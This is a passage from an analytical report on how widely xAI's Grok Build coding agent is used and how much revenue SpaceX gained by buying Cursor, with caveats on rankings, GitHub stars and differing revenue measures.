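The third test of the target was developers' use, and at mid-year there was little to measure because Grok Build was only weeks old. Amplifying ranked it 41st of 47 coding agents, but the ranking depends mainly on changes to public GitHub projects that a program can trace to a particular agent. Grok Build submits its work under the programmer's own name, so Amplifying could not count it. The site warns against taking this as a sign of low use.

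Amplifying also counted 27,102 GitHub stars for Grok Build's source code, or 1.6% of the stars for all the agents it tracks. A star is only a bookmark, and some people may have saved the code after the July uploads to inspect it. The site lists no revenue or other business figures for the tool.

SpaceX acquired its large coding business by buying Cursor. 凤凰网's *马斯克出手整合AI编程业务* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites SpaceX's financial filing, says Cursor brought in $608 million between the purchase on August 14 and the end of September. Over 48 days, that is nearly $12.7 million a day, or about $4.6 billion a year. At the start of the year, SpaceX's whole AI division, including X, was taking in less than that.

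Cursor's annualised revenue was already $3 billion in May, before any jointly trained Grok model existed, so about two thirds of the $4.6 billion was existing business that SpaceX bought. Grok could account for at most the other $1.6 billion, and probably much less. Cursor's revenue had grown from $2 billion in February, and at that pace it would have reached about $4.3 billion by early September without Grok. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 may have added to the growth or prevented a slowdown, but the revenue figures show no clear jump after their release.

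These figures were also measured differently. Cursor's earlier numbers were annualised, while the $608 million is revenue SpaceX recorded under accounting rules. The difference in method alone could account for a gap of $300 million a year.

The share of Cursor's work that Grok models do would be a better measure, but neither xAI nor Cursor has published it. In August, Cursor gave a figure for OpenAI's models but not for Grok, and IDC gave no figure for Grok 4.6's use in the editor.

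Even a rise in Grok's share would be hard to interpret under the October plans, because programmers might choose Grok for its quality or because, unlike Claude, it costs nothing extra. User counts are also ambiguous now that the editor is called Grok Build. xAI could report the editor's million daily users as Grok Build users even if most of them were running Claude.
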